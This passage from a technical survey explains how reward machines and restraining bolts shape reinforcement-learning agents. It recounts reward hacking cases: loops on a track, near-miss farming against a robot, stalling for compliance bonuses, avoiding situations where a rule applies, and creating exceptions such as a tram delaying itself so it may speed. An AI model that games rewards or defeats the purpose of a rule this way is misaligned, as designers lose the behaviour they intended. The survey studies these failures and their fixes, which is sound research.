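A smaller environment makes it easier to see what such a memory has to contain. Anwar, Malik and colleagues built one, LapGridWorld, for *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021). An agent moves clockwise or anti-clockwise round a rectangular track on an 11 × 11 grid, and gets a reward of 3 every time it moves onto a tile marked with a dollar sign. The designers wanted it to go round the track clockwise. Agents trained on this reward instead stepped back and forth on a single marked tile, and got more reward than an expert who went round.

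LapGridWorld resembles the boat race in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of test environments. Some of the environments score the agent with a performance function that differs from the reward it sees. In these, two then-recent deep-learning agents, A2C and Rainbow, learned to collect the visible reward quite well but scored poorly on the performance function.

Suppose the LapGridWorld track runs round the edge of the grid and has 40 cells, with four marked tiles, A, B, C and D, ten steps apart. In a run of 200 steps, the length Anwar and colleagues used, an agent that starts next to A and goes clockwise enters a marked tile 20 times and earns a reward of 60. An agent that steps on and off A enters it 100 times and earns 300. Stepping back and forth earns more reward whenever fewer than half the cells are marked.

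The following machine pays the same 3 per tile, but only if the agent reaches the tiles in order:

| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ | A | u₁ | 3 |
| u₁ | B | u₂ | 3 |
| u₂ | C | u₃ | 3 |
| u₃ | D | u₀ | 3 |
| any | anything else | unchanged | 0 |

The clockwise agent still earns 60. The agent that steps on and off A earns 3 on its first entry and nothing afterwards, because the machine's next transition requires B. The machine has a loop with a positive reward of 12 per lap, but going around that loop is the intended task. The machine is almost the same as the patrol machine of Toro Icarte and colleagues, except that theirs gives reward only on the last transition.

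Requiring the agent to visit tiles in order does not always prevent reward hacking. Suppose a track has only two marked tiles, 10 steps apart on one side and 30 on the other. Going back and forth along the short side visits them in the same order as going round the track, so the requirement only rules out repeated visits to the same tile. An agent that goes back and forth earns 3 every 10 steps, while one that goes round the track earns 6 every 40.

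The machine works if the clockwise distance from each tile to the next is less than half the track. Clockwise is then the fastest route to each next reward, so once the agent has reached its first tile, going round clockwise collects every reward as early as possible and is optimal for any discount factor. The designer needs at least three tiles, suitably spread out, because the distances between two tiles add up to the whole track and so can't both be less than half of it.

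The same idea would have prevented the boat's exploit. A designer could place gates across the whole width of the course and have the machine give a reward for each gate in turn, with the finish line as a terminal state. Circling in the lagoon would then earn nothing, and the total reward would have a fixed limit. Gates are better than the game's own targets because a boat could miss a target, and the machine would then stay in the same state and give no further reward.

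Anwar and colleagues repaired LapGridWorld differently, by training a neural network to work out from an expert's behaviour which actions the agent must avoid. They then trained the agent to collect the original reward without taking those actions. With one demonstration of 200 steps, agents matched the expert's performance over five training runs.

Their method needs an example of good behaviour, while the order-enforcing machine needs a designer who knows the order. Their method also learns only rules about the current state and action. Such a rule is enough here, because an agent that may not move anti-clockwise cannot step back onto a tile. But the method could not express a rule that depends on the past, such as "do not return to this tile before visiting the others". Anwar and colleagues did not test an order-enforcing machine, so the case for it rests on the calculation above.

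### Paying only for a new maximum

Huck, Kaiser and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing*, used an agent to look for flaws in a mobile robot that delivers parts in a factory. The agent controlled a simulated worker and had to find ways of walking that made the robot hit the worker. The robot's controller predicted the worker's movements and steered around the worker. In most set-ups, a laser scanner also stopped the robot if anyone came too close.

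The reward at each step depended on the risk. A collision scored between 100 and 200, depending on the speeds of the worker and robot. If the robot was moving but not touching the worker, the score was e^(−d), where d is the distance between them in metres. This is about 0.29 at 1.25 metres and never more than 1. Otherwise the score was 0. At first the agent received the sum of these scores over a run.

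Instead of causing a collision, the agent often walked up to the robot until the scanner stopped it, stepped away so that the robot started again, and repeated this until the run ended after 30 seconds. Two machine states are enough to describe the loop:

| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ (robot moving) | no contact | u₀ | e^(−d) |
| u₀ (robot moving) | scanner stops the robot | u₁ | 0 |
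| u₀ (robot moving) | collision | terminal | 100 to 200 |
| u₁ (robot stopped) | worker steps away | u₀ | e^(−d) |

In some cases this behaviour stalled the simulations completely. Huck and colleagues first tried ending a run if the worker stayed in the scanner's zone for a long time without a collision, which reduced the problem but did not remove it. They then replaced the sum of the risk scores with the maximum, so the agent received nothing until the last step, when it received the highest risk score of the run. Repeating a near miss no longer increased the reward, and they found no reward hacking in the runs scored this way.

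Huck and colleagues compared the two rewards in nine set-ups, with three runs of each. Agents scored by the maximum found more collisions than random walking in 24 of 27 comparisons, against 19 for agents scored by the sum. Simulations using the maximum also took 19% to 61% less time. The time saved is only an indirect measure of the looping, since it was 19% to 29% even in the set-ups without a scanner, where the agent could not use this trick. The comparison is still the best evidence among the recorded cases that the reward caused the behaviour, because they changed the reward but kept the robot and the learning algorithm, and the behaviour disappeared.

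Looping may not have been the best policy for the sum. With a γ of 0.99, even an endless series of near misses is worth less than 100, so an agent that could cause a collision at once would do better that way. Huck and colleagues do not give their discount factor, and collisions were hard to cause when the scanner kept stopping the robot. The agent may have settled for near misses because it could always get them. Scoring by the maximum also helps here, since it removes the steady series of small rewards.

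A reward machine can also score a run by its maximum risk if the designer rounds the risk to a finite number of levels. The machine's state records the highest level so far, and a transition to a higher level gives the difference between the two levels as reward. Suppose the levels are 0, 0.3 for a near miss and 150 for a collision. The first near miss gives 0.3, further near misses give 0, and a collision then gives 149.7. Without discounting, the rewards add up to the highest level reached. The machine can never return to a lower level, so its only loops are transitions from a state to itself, which give 0.

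This repair suits tasks where one success is enough. It would ruin a patrol, because the second lap would earn nothing.

It can also cause trouble in a task with a natural scale of progress. NetHack is a difficult game in which the player must go down through a dungeon, fetch an amulet and return to the surface. Agents win so rarely that a reward for winning alone gives them nothing to learn from, so researchers often use the game's score, which goes up for killing monsters, collecting gold and going deeper. In a 2021 competition described in *AI Finds A Way*, many of the high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and kept killing monsters. A machine that rewarded only a new greatest depth would remove this loop, but it would also reward an agent for rushing down to levels where it cannot survive.

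Rewarding each event only once does not prevent reward hacking if the environment keeps producing new events. Peter Whidden trained an agent to play Pokémon Red and encouraged exploration by rewarding it for every screen that did not closely match one it had already seen. The agent left the first building and then stayed in a part of the starting town with moving water, flowers and people, because the animations kept combining into new screens. Whidden solved the problem by raising the threshold for what counted as new.

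The Pokémon case is borderline. If the event is "new screen", the reward is a one-state machine with a rewarded loop, like the boat's. But the program that detects the event keeps a growing list of past screens, which no automaton with a fixed number of states can do. Also, no screen has to occur twice.

### How common the loops are, and what else goes wrong

Only two of the 26 main anecdotes in *AI Finds A Way*, CoastRunners and the StarCraft shields, clearly involve a rewarded loop. The NetHack competition appears only as an introductory example. This count is weak evidence of how often such loops occur, because the editors had asked researchers for stories in which AI surprised its creators, which would exclude predictable failures.

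The individual cases do not show how common the fault is either. The boat and the bicycle are demonstrations. Anwar and colleagues designed LapGridWorld to be hacked, so its five runs cannot show how often the fault arises by accident. Huck and colleagues describe the looping as frequent in their 27 runs with the summed reward, but do not count it. The mechanism is clearly real, since it has appeared in games, a simulated vehicle and a robot test over more than two decades.

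Many of the other failures in the collection would still occur with a perfect automaton. In another NetHack experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a character called the Oracle, who lives several levels down. The program recorded success in 40% of attempts, far more than with earlier methods. But the agent had stayed on the first level, where it killed and ate a yellow mould that causes hallucinations. Monsters then changed their appearance at every step, and when one next to the agent looked like the Oracle, the program recorded a success. The automaton for this task has a single rewarded transition, on "Oracle reached", and that transition is correct. The error was in detecting the event, as it was when a robot hand blocked a camera's view so that it seemed to be holding an object.

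Other agents exploited the environment even though the reward and the events were both right. In early experiments on the same StarCraft benchmark, agents learned to run out of the area where they had control. The game's built-in program then took over their units and won the battles for them. The reward was for winning, and the teams did win. The developers fixed this by changing what happened at the boundary. Changing the transitions or constants of a machine whose only input was the result of the battle could not have fixed it.

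## Paying an agent for every step of compliance

In those recorded cases, the looping agents had to repeat an event on every lap, such as hitting a target or stepping onto a tile. An automaton can also give reward for as long as a condition holds, such as "no rule broken so far", and the agent then earns reward by letting time pass. Researchers ran into this problem with restraining bolts, which add rules to an agent that already has its own task.

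### The bolt and its automata

De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2019), in *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, named the method after the device that keeps droids obedient in Star Wars. An authority, who need not be the agent's designer, writes a set of temporal-logic formulas and attaches a reward to each. Software turns every formula into an automaton, which reads events from the bolt's own sensors. The agent doesn't see those events, only the current state of each automaton. At every step it receives

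its own reward + the rewards of all formulas whose automata are now in an accepting state.

Each formula thus becomes a small reward machine, and the agent maximises the sum of these machines and its original reward.

In one example from De Giacomo and colleagues, a robot serves drinks and snacks at a party. The bolt requires it to give every guest exactly one drink and one snack, and to serve no alcohol to minors. Only the bolt can tell the guests apart. In a simulation with two guests, the robot learned to meet the specification after about a minute of training. De Giacomo and colleagues don't guarantee that a trained agent will obey its bolt, and they leave the size of the rewards outside the scope of their paper.

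An automaton is in an accepting state when the run so far satisfies its formula. For the party robot, this happens only after the last delivery. The software also ended an episode as soon as the run satisfied the formula, so the robot could not collect the reward repeatedly. Alternatively, a formula can include a "Done" event, which occurs at the end of an episode and delays the reward until then.

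### A rule that holds when nothing happens

Now take a conditional rule: whenever the agent is at a tree, it must not extract wood. The bolt turns it into this automaton:

| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ (rule unbroken, accepting) | wood extracted at a tree | u₁ | 0 |
| u₀ (rule unbroken, accepting) | anything else | u₀ | r |
| u₁ (rule broken) | anything | u₁ | 0 |

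An agent in the middle of a desert satisfies this rule, and so earns r, at every step. The transition from u₀ to itself is a loop with a positive lap reward, and the agent can repeat it without any particular event occurring. Ending the episode at the first satisfaction doesn't help, because u₀ is accepting from the start and the episode would end immediately.

Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024) ran into this problem in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, where they used bolts to teach agents norms, which are rules that an agent ought to follow but can break. Their agents prolonged runs to collect more of the compliance reward and got stuck in cycles. These trained agents exploited a loop in an explicit automaton, and the papers on reward machines record no such case. Neufeld et al. describe the behavior very briefly and give no counts or scores.

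### The merchant example

Neufeld and colleagues explain the behaviour with a small map that has a dangerous area, a rock with ore, a tree with wood, and a market at the far end. A merchant earns 50 points for extracting a resource and 100 for unloading it at the market. The bolt forbids extracting wood and gives a bonus r for compliance. The merchant starts in the dangerous area, where bandits attack. It can fight its way out or try to escape, but trying to escape always fails.

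They compare three policies:

- **Obey.** The merchant fights, extracts only the ore and sells it.
- **Break the rule.** The merchant fights, extracts both ore and wood, and sells both.
- **Stall.** The merchant stays where it is and keeps trying to escape. After 15 attempts its damage reaches the limit and it loses 50 points.

The values of these policies, measured from the dangerous area, are

V(obey) = 50γ² + 100γ¹⁰ + r(1 + γ + … + γ⁹)

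V(break) = 50γ² + 50γ⁴ + 200γ¹⁰ + r(1 + γ + … + γ⁹) − rγ⁴

V(stall) = r(1 + γ + … + γ¹⁴) − 50γ¹⁵.

Obeying is worth more than breaking the rule only if r > 50 + 100γ⁶. With γ = 0.9, that is 103.14. Obeying is worth more than stalling only if

r < (50 + 100γ⁸ + 50γ¹³) / (γ⁸(1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴)),

which is 59.99. No constant meets both requirements. Working out the values for a few bonuses shows what the merchant does instead:

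| Policy | Value at γ = 0.9 | r = 50 | r = 80 | r = 110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obey | 75.37 + 6.513r | 401.0 | 596.4 | 791.8 |
| Break the rule | 143.04 + 5.857r | 435.9 | 611.6 | 787.3 |
| Stall | −10.29 + 7.941r | 386.8 | 625.0 | 863.2 |

The merchant takes the wood if the bonus is below about 73.6 and stays with the bandits if it is above that. Raising the bonus to make the rule matter more only changes which bad behaviour is optimal.

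The impossibility depends on the second formula subtracting only one bonus, rγ⁴, when the merchant breaks the rule, as if the automaton returned to its accepting state on the next step. The automaton in the table above instead stays in u₁ and gives no bonus for the rest of the run. With that automaton, the lower limit on r drops from 103.14 to 22.01, and any bonus between 22.01 and 59.99 makes obeying the best of the three policies. But this range shrinks if the merchant can stall for longer, and it vanishes at about 50 attempts. With no limit on the number of attempts, r would have to be above 22.01 and below 21.62.

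Changing the discount factor could also help. With γ = 0.8 and the original formulas, any bonus between about 76 and 123 works. Neufeld and colleagues considered a different γ, but a designer may already have tuned the discount factor for the agent's main task.

Giving the bonus once, at the end of a run without violations, also works with these numbers. A bonus of 175 is enough to make obeying better than taking the wood, and discounting now gives the merchant a reason to finish early. But after one violation, the merchant has no bonus left to lose and can keep breaking the rule.

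A bonus of r for every compliant step is the same as a constant reward of r for every step, minus a penalty of r for each violation. Over a run of N steps with discount factor γ, the constant reward adds up to r(1 − γᴺ) / (1 − γ). If all runs have the same length, or none ever end, this total is the same for every policy and doesn't affect which one is best. If the agent can influence N, the total can affect which policy is best, so it's natural to drop the constant reward and keep the penalty.

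### Charging for violations

Neufeld and colleagues make this change by negating the formula. In the bolt, they replace "the merchant never extracts wood at a tree" with "at some point the merchant extracts wood at a tree", and give it a reward of −r. The automaton now reaches its accepting state when the merchant breaks the rule. They trace the idea to a 1958 paper by the logician Alan Ross Anderson, who analysed an obligation to do something as a statement that failing to do it brings a sanction.

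On the small map, obeying is now worth 75.37, breaking the rule is worth 143.04 − 0.656r, and stalling is worth −10.29. The charge r must still exceed 103.14, but it no longer has an upper limit, because raising it no longer makes stalling more attractive.

Rewarding the agent only when the rule applies and the agent obeys it would create a new loop. The merchant could stand at the tree without touching the wood and collect r for every step.

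Once the "at some point" in the negated formula has come true, it stays true, so the automaton would remain in its accepting state and penalize the merchant at every remaining step, whatever the merchant did. A second violation would add no further penalty. Neufeld and colleagues therefore return the automaton to its initial state after each violation. If a rule requires the agent to maintain a condition until a deadline, the automaton instead returns to its state just before the violation, because the rule is still in force.

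They tested the reset on a larger map with two rules. The merchant lost 5 points for entering a dangerous area and 120 for failing to give up its goods when attacked there. The second rule is a contrary-to-duty obligation, which applies only after the agent has broken another rule. The merchant had to cross one dangerous area, where it gave up its goods. It then avoided a second dangerous area, even though the route through it offered more resources. According to Neufeld and colleagues, the merchant would not have avoided the second area without the reset, because the penalty would have applied either way.

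For permissions, the bolt adds a positive reward that cancels the charge. In one example, extracting wood lost the merchant 100 points, but extracting it while carrying none also earned 100. The merchant extracted wood once and then stopped. Another rule required the merchant to reach the market before sunset, with a charge of 50 for being late, and the merchant took a shorter, less profitable route. These examples show that the method can express different kinds of rule. They don't measure how much less agents stall under charges than under bonuses. Neufeld and colleagues also still chose the charges by trial and error.

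### Computing the penalties

Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2025), in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, replaced the trial and error with a calculation. "MORL" stands for multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which a policy has several returns instead of one. Here, each rule has its own return, equal to minus the discounted number of violations, and the agent's original task has another. The designer ranks the rules, and the method then works as follows:

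1. An algorithm called convex hull value iteration finds the policies that are optimal for at least one choice of penalties.
2. From these, the program selects the policy with the fewest expected violations of the top rule. It settles ties by the second rule, and so on down the ranking.
3. A linear program finds the smallest penalties for which the selected policy beats all the others by a small margin.
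4. The agent learns in the usual way, with those penalties added to its own reward.

If the three policies were the only ones on the small map, the third step would give a penalty just above 103.14.

Neufeld and colleagues call a policy maximally compliant if it is optimal for every rule's return at once. They prove that such a policy minimises the expected discounted number of times each rule is violated. It exists if every state has at least one action that is optimal for all the rules. When rules conflict, there may be no such action, and the ranking then determines which rules take priority. They also prove that a policy respecting the ranking always exists, and that any policy optimal for the computed penalties respects it.

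Because the guarantee applies to the discounted number of violations, an agent can score better by putting off one violation and then committing two. With γ = 0.9, one violation now counts as 1, while two violations seven steps later count as 2 × 0.9⁷, or about 0.96. The guarantee also concerns optimal policies, which a learning algorithm may fail to find.

In the main case study, reaching the market before sunset ranked above staying out of dangerous areas, and every route to the market crossed at least one such area. The computed penalties were 15.5 for being late and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area. The agent, a merchant, crossed the first area, avoided the second and arrived on time. The penalties depend on what the agent would gain by breaking each rule, which includes its reward for selling goods at the market, so a more important rule can have a smaller penalty, as it did here.

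For the earlier pair of rules about danger and giving up goods, the calculation gave penalties of 2.9 and 67.7. Neufeld and colleagues had chosen 5 and 120 by hand. A third study used separate estimates for each rule to change the rules during a run. A permission to take wood came into force after 15 steps, and the merchant left the first tree alone and took wood from the second. The computed penalty for the ban on wood was 88.1.

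The calculation takes a lot of time and memory because the number of candidate policies can grow exponentially with the number of states, and each rule multiplies the number of states. Even though the map in the main case study was small enough to print in a figure, finding the two penalties took about two and a half hours and up to 256 GB of memory.

### Searching for penalties in Pac-Man

Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, gave up the exact calculation to use neural networks in a larger environment. They also object to strict ranking. If avoiding collisions ranks first for a self-driving car, the car should never leave the garage, because every trip carries some risk and staying parked carries none. With a finite penalty, a trip can be worth the risk. If a trip is worth 1 and has a one-in-100,000 chance of a collision,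 the car drives only when the collision penalty is below 100,000.

Their alternative is to try out penalties, train agents on them and score the resulting behaviour. The score is

mean game score / highest possible game score + the sum over all rules of bʷ × compliance,

where compliance is 1 for no violations and 0 for the largest possible number, and w is the rule's rank. A very large b approaches strict ranking. With a smaller b, a big improvement on a minor rule can outweigh a slight loss on a major one. They used b = 10.

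The test environment was a version of the arcade game Pac-Man with 55 food pellets and two ghosts. The player earned 10 points per pellet, 200 for eating a ghost while it was temporarily vulnerable, and 500 for winning. The player lost 1 point per step and 500 for being caught by a ghost. The rules included a ban on eating ghosts, permission to eat the blue ghost, and a duty to eat a ghost before reaching 100 points.

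For each set of rules, Neufeld and colleagues tried 100 combinations of penalties between 50 and 5,000. They trained five agents on each combination and averaged the results over 1,000 games per agent. They then trained 20 new agents on the best combination and let each play 10,000 games. The table gives some of the results for two standard learning algorithms, deep Q-networks (DQN) and proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

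| Rules | Algorithm | Violations per game | Games won | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | DQN | (3.71 ghosts eaten) | 84% | 1,490 |
| Eat no ghosts | DQN | 0.009 | 93% | 869 |
| Eat no ghosts | PPO | 0.005 | 89% | 839 |
| Eat no ghosts except the blue one | DQN | 0.053 | 90% | 1,214 |
| Eat a ghost before 100 points | PPO | 0.056 | 83% | 1,441 |
| Eat a ghost before 100 points, otherwise none | PPO | 0.036 missed deadlines, 1.03 ghosts eaten | 82% | 909 |
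| Eat a ghost before 100 points, otherwise none | DQN | 0.406 missed deadlines, 0.093 ghosts eaten | 18% | 44 |

The ban on eating ghosts lowered the mean DQN score by 621 points. Unrestricted agents ate an average of 3.71 ghosts, worth 742 points, so the restricted agents scored more in the rest of the game. When the ban conflicted with the duty to eat a ghost, PPO agents came close to the ideal of eating exactly one.

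Under the plain ban, two earlier methods averaged 0.06 and 0.19 violations per game in published results, well above the averages here. With the permission for the blue ghost, all the methods had similar results. When agents learned from screen images instead of prepared features, they still followed the ban, but training failed for rule sets in which the ban and the duty conflicted.

In a separate comparison, raising b slightly improved compliance with the higher-ranked rule but greatly worsened compliance with the lower-ranked one. This supports the criticism of strict ranking, although someone still has to choose b. The search also takes a lot of computation. For rule sets that needed 20 million training steps, training one agent took around five hours on a single processor core, so 500 agents would take about 2,500 hours of processor time.

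### Keeping out of a rule's reach

If an agent's bolt gives only penalties, the most the agent can get from it is zero. It gets zero by obeying a rule, but also by avoiding every situation where the rule applies. This avoidance is often harmless when the rule is a ban, since a merchant who stays away from trees takes no wood, but it is worse when the rule is a duty. If a care robot is penalized whenever it sees someone fall and doesn't call for help, it can avoid the penalty by staying out of rooms where people are likely to fall.

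In one test with the 2025 merchant, Neufeld and colleagues imposed only the ban on dangerous areas. Every route to the market crossed such an area, so the merchant circled near its home until the episode timed out. The agent stalled again even though penalties had replaced the bonuses. Under strict ranking this is the correct solution, because circling violates no rule and the agent's own task always comes last. The studies of the two rules about danger and giving up goods could not reveal this problem, because the environment forced the merchant to keep moving towards the market.

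The last row of the Pac-Man table may contain another example. An agent can't miss the 100-point deadline if it never scores 100 points. The DQN agents missed the deadline in 41% of games and ate a ghost in at most 9%, so in at least half of all games they did neither and never reached 100 points. They may have stopped eating pellets, or ghosts may have caught them early. Neufeld and colleagues report that these agents had difficulty with the conflicting rules, but do not say which of the two happened. PPO agents with the same penalties usually ate a ghost and won, so the learning algorithm made the difference.

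### Arranging an exception

Permissions give the agent another way to get around a rule. Alcaraz (2026), in the doctoral thesis *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, calls this norm avoidance. The agent follows the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose, for example by deliberately making an exception apply. Some people reportedly did this during the COVID-19 lockdowns by adopting dogs so that they would be allowed outside.

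In one of the thesis's examples, a tram may exceed the speed limit only when it is behind schedule. The tram gets more reward for carrying more passengers, so it waits at a stop until it is late and then speeds. With a restraining bolt, the penalty for speeding would be −r and the permission would add r, for a total of zero. Raising r wouldn't help, because the permission would still cancel the penalty. In another example, a Pac-Man agent may eat an orange ghost in self-defence if it is next to one. Since ghosts are worth points, the agent has a reason to walk up to orange ghosts.

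Alcaraz treats norm avoidance as separate from reward hacking because the agent still completes its task. But if the designer's objective includes the purpose of the rule, the tram's behaviour is reward hacking too.

The thesis defines the behaviour in terms of the agent's options. An agent that acts against a suspended rule has a good excuse in two situations:

- Something outside the agent's control suspended the rule, and the agent had no compliant route to its goal.
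- The agent suspended the rule itself while following a compliant route to some goal, and every compliant route to that goal would have suspended it.

Without such an excuse, the action counts as norm avoidance. (As written, the formal definition requires both excuses at once, but they describe different causes, and the worked examples make sense only if one is enough.) The agent is responsible for suspending a rule if another available action would have made the suspension less likely.

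Alcaraz proposes three methods that choose actions by a strict ranking of objectives, and tests them on six small diagrams of possible moves:

| Method | Objectives in order | Correct cases |
|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | reward | 1 of 6 |
| Lex | fewest violations; least use of exceptions the agent created; reward | 4 of 6 |
| Lex-C | as Lex, but before reward: most goals reached, then most compliance with suspended rules | 5 of 6 |
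| Lex-O | as Lex-C, but forgives exceptions that arose on a compliant route to another goal | 6 of 6 |

With Lex, the tram leaves on time. Lex-C also handles a car that may drive on the pavement if the road is blocked, but should take a detour if there is one. Lex-O adds the case of a household that uses less than its share of energy to help its neighbours, and may then buy extra under an exception meant for households that fall short.

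This shows that the definition can be put into practice, but not yet that it works in realistic environments. Alcaraz chose the six cases to cover the situations in the definition, and every action in them has only one possible outcome. When outcomes are uncertain, a strict ranking brings back the problem of the car in the garage. Alcaraz suggests allowing a margin of tolerance at each level of the ranking. Lex-C and Lex-O also need a designer to specify which states count as reaching a goal.

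An automaton could apply the same idea by using its states to record why a rule is suspended. For the tram, it would have one state for a delay caused by traffic and another for a delay caused by waiting too long at a stop, and it would cancel the speeding penalty only when traffic caused the delay. The labelling function would then have to detect the cause of the delay as well as the delay.

Designers can also write too few exceptions. *Built to Behave*, a diploma thesis (Tulcan, 2026), extends the ranked bolts so that an agent may break a rule when the values behind the rule justify it, even if nobody wrote an exception for that situation. The designer then relies less on a complete list of permissions, but has to make sure that the agent can't create the justification for itself.

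## Rewarding visits to accepting states in endless tasks

The formulas behind restraining bolts describe runs that end, but a task such as patrolling never ends. No finite stretch of behaviour can determine whether a robot has done such a task, because it may complete a thousand rounds and then stop. The specification therefore has to be a condition on the whole infinite run, and the designer has to translate it into rewards that the agent receives at each step. The obvious way to do this can make an agent prefer a policy that fails half the time to one that never fails.

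### Conditions on infinite runs

Take the task "visit A and B for ever, and never enter C". An automaton can track it as follows:

| Machine state | Event | Next machine state |
|---|---|---|
| u₀ (A comes next) | A | u₁ |
| u₁ (B comes next) | B | u₂ |
| u₂ (round complete, accepting) | A | u₁ |
| u₂ (round complete, accepting) | neither A nor C | u₀ |
| any | C | trap |

Any other event leaves the machine state unchanged, and the automaton never leaves the trap. The agent does the task if and only if the automaton returns to u₂ infinitely often. This is a Büchi condition, which a run satisfies if at least one accepting state occurs infinitely often. The frequency doesn't matter, so a robot satisfies the condition whether it completes a round every ten steps or every ten thousand.

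A Rabin condition consists of pairs, each with a set of good states and a set of bad states. A run satisfies the condition if, for at least one pair, it visits good states infinitely often and bad states only finitely often. This covers tasks such as "from some point on, stay in A forever", which no deterministic Büchi automaton can express. For this task, the good state is "in A" and the bad state is "outside A", so the agent may leave A many times as long as it eventually stays there. Deterministic Rabin automata can express every formula of linear temporal logic.

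### One constant for good states, one for bad

In *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes*, Sadigh, Kim and colleagues (2014) form the product of the Markov decision process and a Rabin automaton. They pick one of the automaton's pairs and give the agent a positive constant for every step in a good state, a negative constant for every step in a bad state, and 0 elsewhere. If the automaton has several pairs, they train one policy for each and then check which, if any, satisfies the task. They tested this on a 5 × 5 grid with the task above, using constants of 500 and −500 and a discount factor of 0.98.

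They also stated a theorem for tasks that some policy satisfies with probability 1. For at least one pair, any algorithm that maximises the return will find such a policy if the discount factor is close enough to 1 and the penalty is large enough. They left open what happens when no policy satisfies the task with probability 1.

The theorem is false, because the return grows with the number of visits to accepting states and the task doesn't depend on that number. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) points out that a policy sure to make an accepting transition every ten steps is better than one that has a 50% chance of never making any but otherwise makes one at every step.

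In a constructed example, a robot must keep inspecting a pump forever and gets a reward of 1 for each inspection. Its first step takes it through one of two doors, and it can't go back.

- The left door opens on a long circuit, which takes the robot past the pump on every tenth step.
- The right door has a 50% chance of leading straight to the pump, where the robot can make an inspection at every step. Otherwise it leads to a room with no pump and no exit.

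The left door satisfies the task with probability 1 and the right door with probability 0.5. But the average reward per step is 0.1 for the left door and 0.5 for the right. With γ = 0.99, the returns are

left: γ¹⁰ / (1 − γ¹⁰) = 9.5

right: 0.5 × γ / (1 − γ) = 49.5,

so an agent that maximises its return gambles. It would still gamble if the right door led to the pump only 10% of the time, since the break-even chance at this discount factor is 9.6%. Moving γ closer to 1 raises the break-even chance, but never above 10%.

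Multiplying the reward by a positive constant doesn't change which door is better, since both returns scale equally. A penalty would help if the bad outcome were a visible violation such as entering C. With a penalty of w for every step in the trap, the right door would average 0.5 − 0.5w, which is less than the left door's 0.1 once w is above 0.8. But being in the room without a pump breaks no rule. The automaton there is waiting for the next inspection, as it is for nine out of ten steps on the circuit. If the designer adds a penalty of c for every step of waiting, the left door averages 0.1 − 0.9c and the right door 0.5 − 0.5c, so the right door's advantage grows.

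The proof by Sadigh and colleagues fails at dead ends like this room. They suppose that an optimal policy gets stuck in a set of states with no good ones. They then compare it, starting from one of those states, with a policy that satisfies the task, and assume that the second policy would reach good states from there too. That assumption is false here because no policy can reach the pump from the room, and the policy that satisfies the task does so by never entering it.

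### The published counterexamples

Hahn and colleagues give two counterexamples, one of which is for a Büchi condition and resembles the two doors. In the starting cell, one action guarantees success and another has a random result, with probability p of the better outcome. If every accepting transition has the same positive reward, the policy with the highest average reward takes the risky action whenever p is above 0.5. The automaton's bad set is empty, so the scheme has no state to penalize.

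The Rabin counterexample has a different cause. The agent starts in one corner of a 2 × 2 grid and can rest or move. A move takes it to the other cell in its row with probability p, and to the other cell in its column with probability 1 − p. The two cells next to the start are safe, and the cell diagonally opposite is forbidden. The task is to eventually stay forever in either safe cell. The agent can do this by moving once and then resting.

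The automaton has one pair for each safe cell, though, and the scheme rewards only one pair at a time. If the rewards favour the cell in the same row, an agent that lands in the other safe cell moves on, at the risk of entering the forbidden one. From there it returns to the start with probability 1 − p, so its chance x of settling in the favoured cell satisfies

x = p + (1 − p)²x, which gives x = 1 / (2 − p).

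For the other pair, the chance is 1 / (1 + p). With p = 0.5, both chances are 2/3. Training one policy per pair therefore produces two policies that each fail a third of the time, although another policy never fails the same task.

### Ending the run in success

Hahn and colleagues repair the scheme by no longer rewarding each visit. Instead, whenever the automaton makes an accepting transition, the run ends in success with a small probability 1 − ζ and otherwise continues as before. The agent maximises the probability of ending in success, which is equivalent to receiving a single undiscounted reward of 1 on success.

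With this change, the frequency of visits no longer matters. The probability that a run continues after n inspections is ζⁿ, which shrinks to 0 as n grows. The run therefore ends in success with probability 1 behind the left door, where the robot makes inspections forever, and with probability 0.5 behind the right door. These probabilities are the same for every ζ between 0 and 1, and more frequent inspections only make the run end sooner. The agent can collect the reward only once, so no loop has a positive lap reward.

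They also replace the Rabin automaton with a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton, which can express the same tasks. This automaton requires one guess during the run and is deterministic afterwards. The agent makes the guess as an extra action and fails if the guess is wrong. For "stay in A for ever", the guess is that the agent has entered A for the last time. In the 2 × 2 grid, the agent can wait to see which safe cell it has reached before guessing that it will stay there, so nobody has to choose a pair in advance.

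If some policy satisfies the task with probability 1, any ζ gives the right result. Otherwise ζ has to be high enough, because a run can end in success at one of a few accepting visits on a route that would later fail the task. Suppose one route makes five accepting visits and then reaches a dead end, while another satisfies the task with probability 0.1 and otherwise makes no accepting visits. With ζ = 0.9, the first route scores 1 − 0.9⁵, about 0.41, and the second scores 0.1. The second route scores higher, as it should, only if ζ is above 0.979.

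Hahn and colleagues prove that such a threshold always exists. It is enough that

(1 − ζ) × f < δ,

where f is the largest expected number of accepting transitions before a run settles into its final pattern, and δ is the difference in success probability between the best policy and the best of the rest. In the example f is 5 and δ is 0.1, so the condition asks for ζ above 0.98. A designer who doesn't know the environment knows neither f nor δ.

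Removing the discount also means the agent loses nothing by waiting. In another of their examples, the agent has one state and two actions. Both actions return to that state, but only one is accepting. Both have a value of 1, because the agent can always take the accepting one later. An agent that puts it off every time never does the task. Their software avoids this by choosing at random among the actions with the highest value.

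They tested the method on 21 small models, including both counterexamples, and confirmed the results with a model checker, a program that computes exact probabilities from a full description of the environment. In one test, one route went through many accepting transitions but ended in failure, while another ended in success. Any ζ ranks these routes correctly in theory, but at low values the learner couldn't distinguish them and mixed them evenly. Its estimate for the bad route reached the true value of 0 only at ζ = 0.9999. At that setting, a run ends in success only about once in 10,000 accepting transitions, so the agent has very little to learn from.

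### Discounting at accepting states

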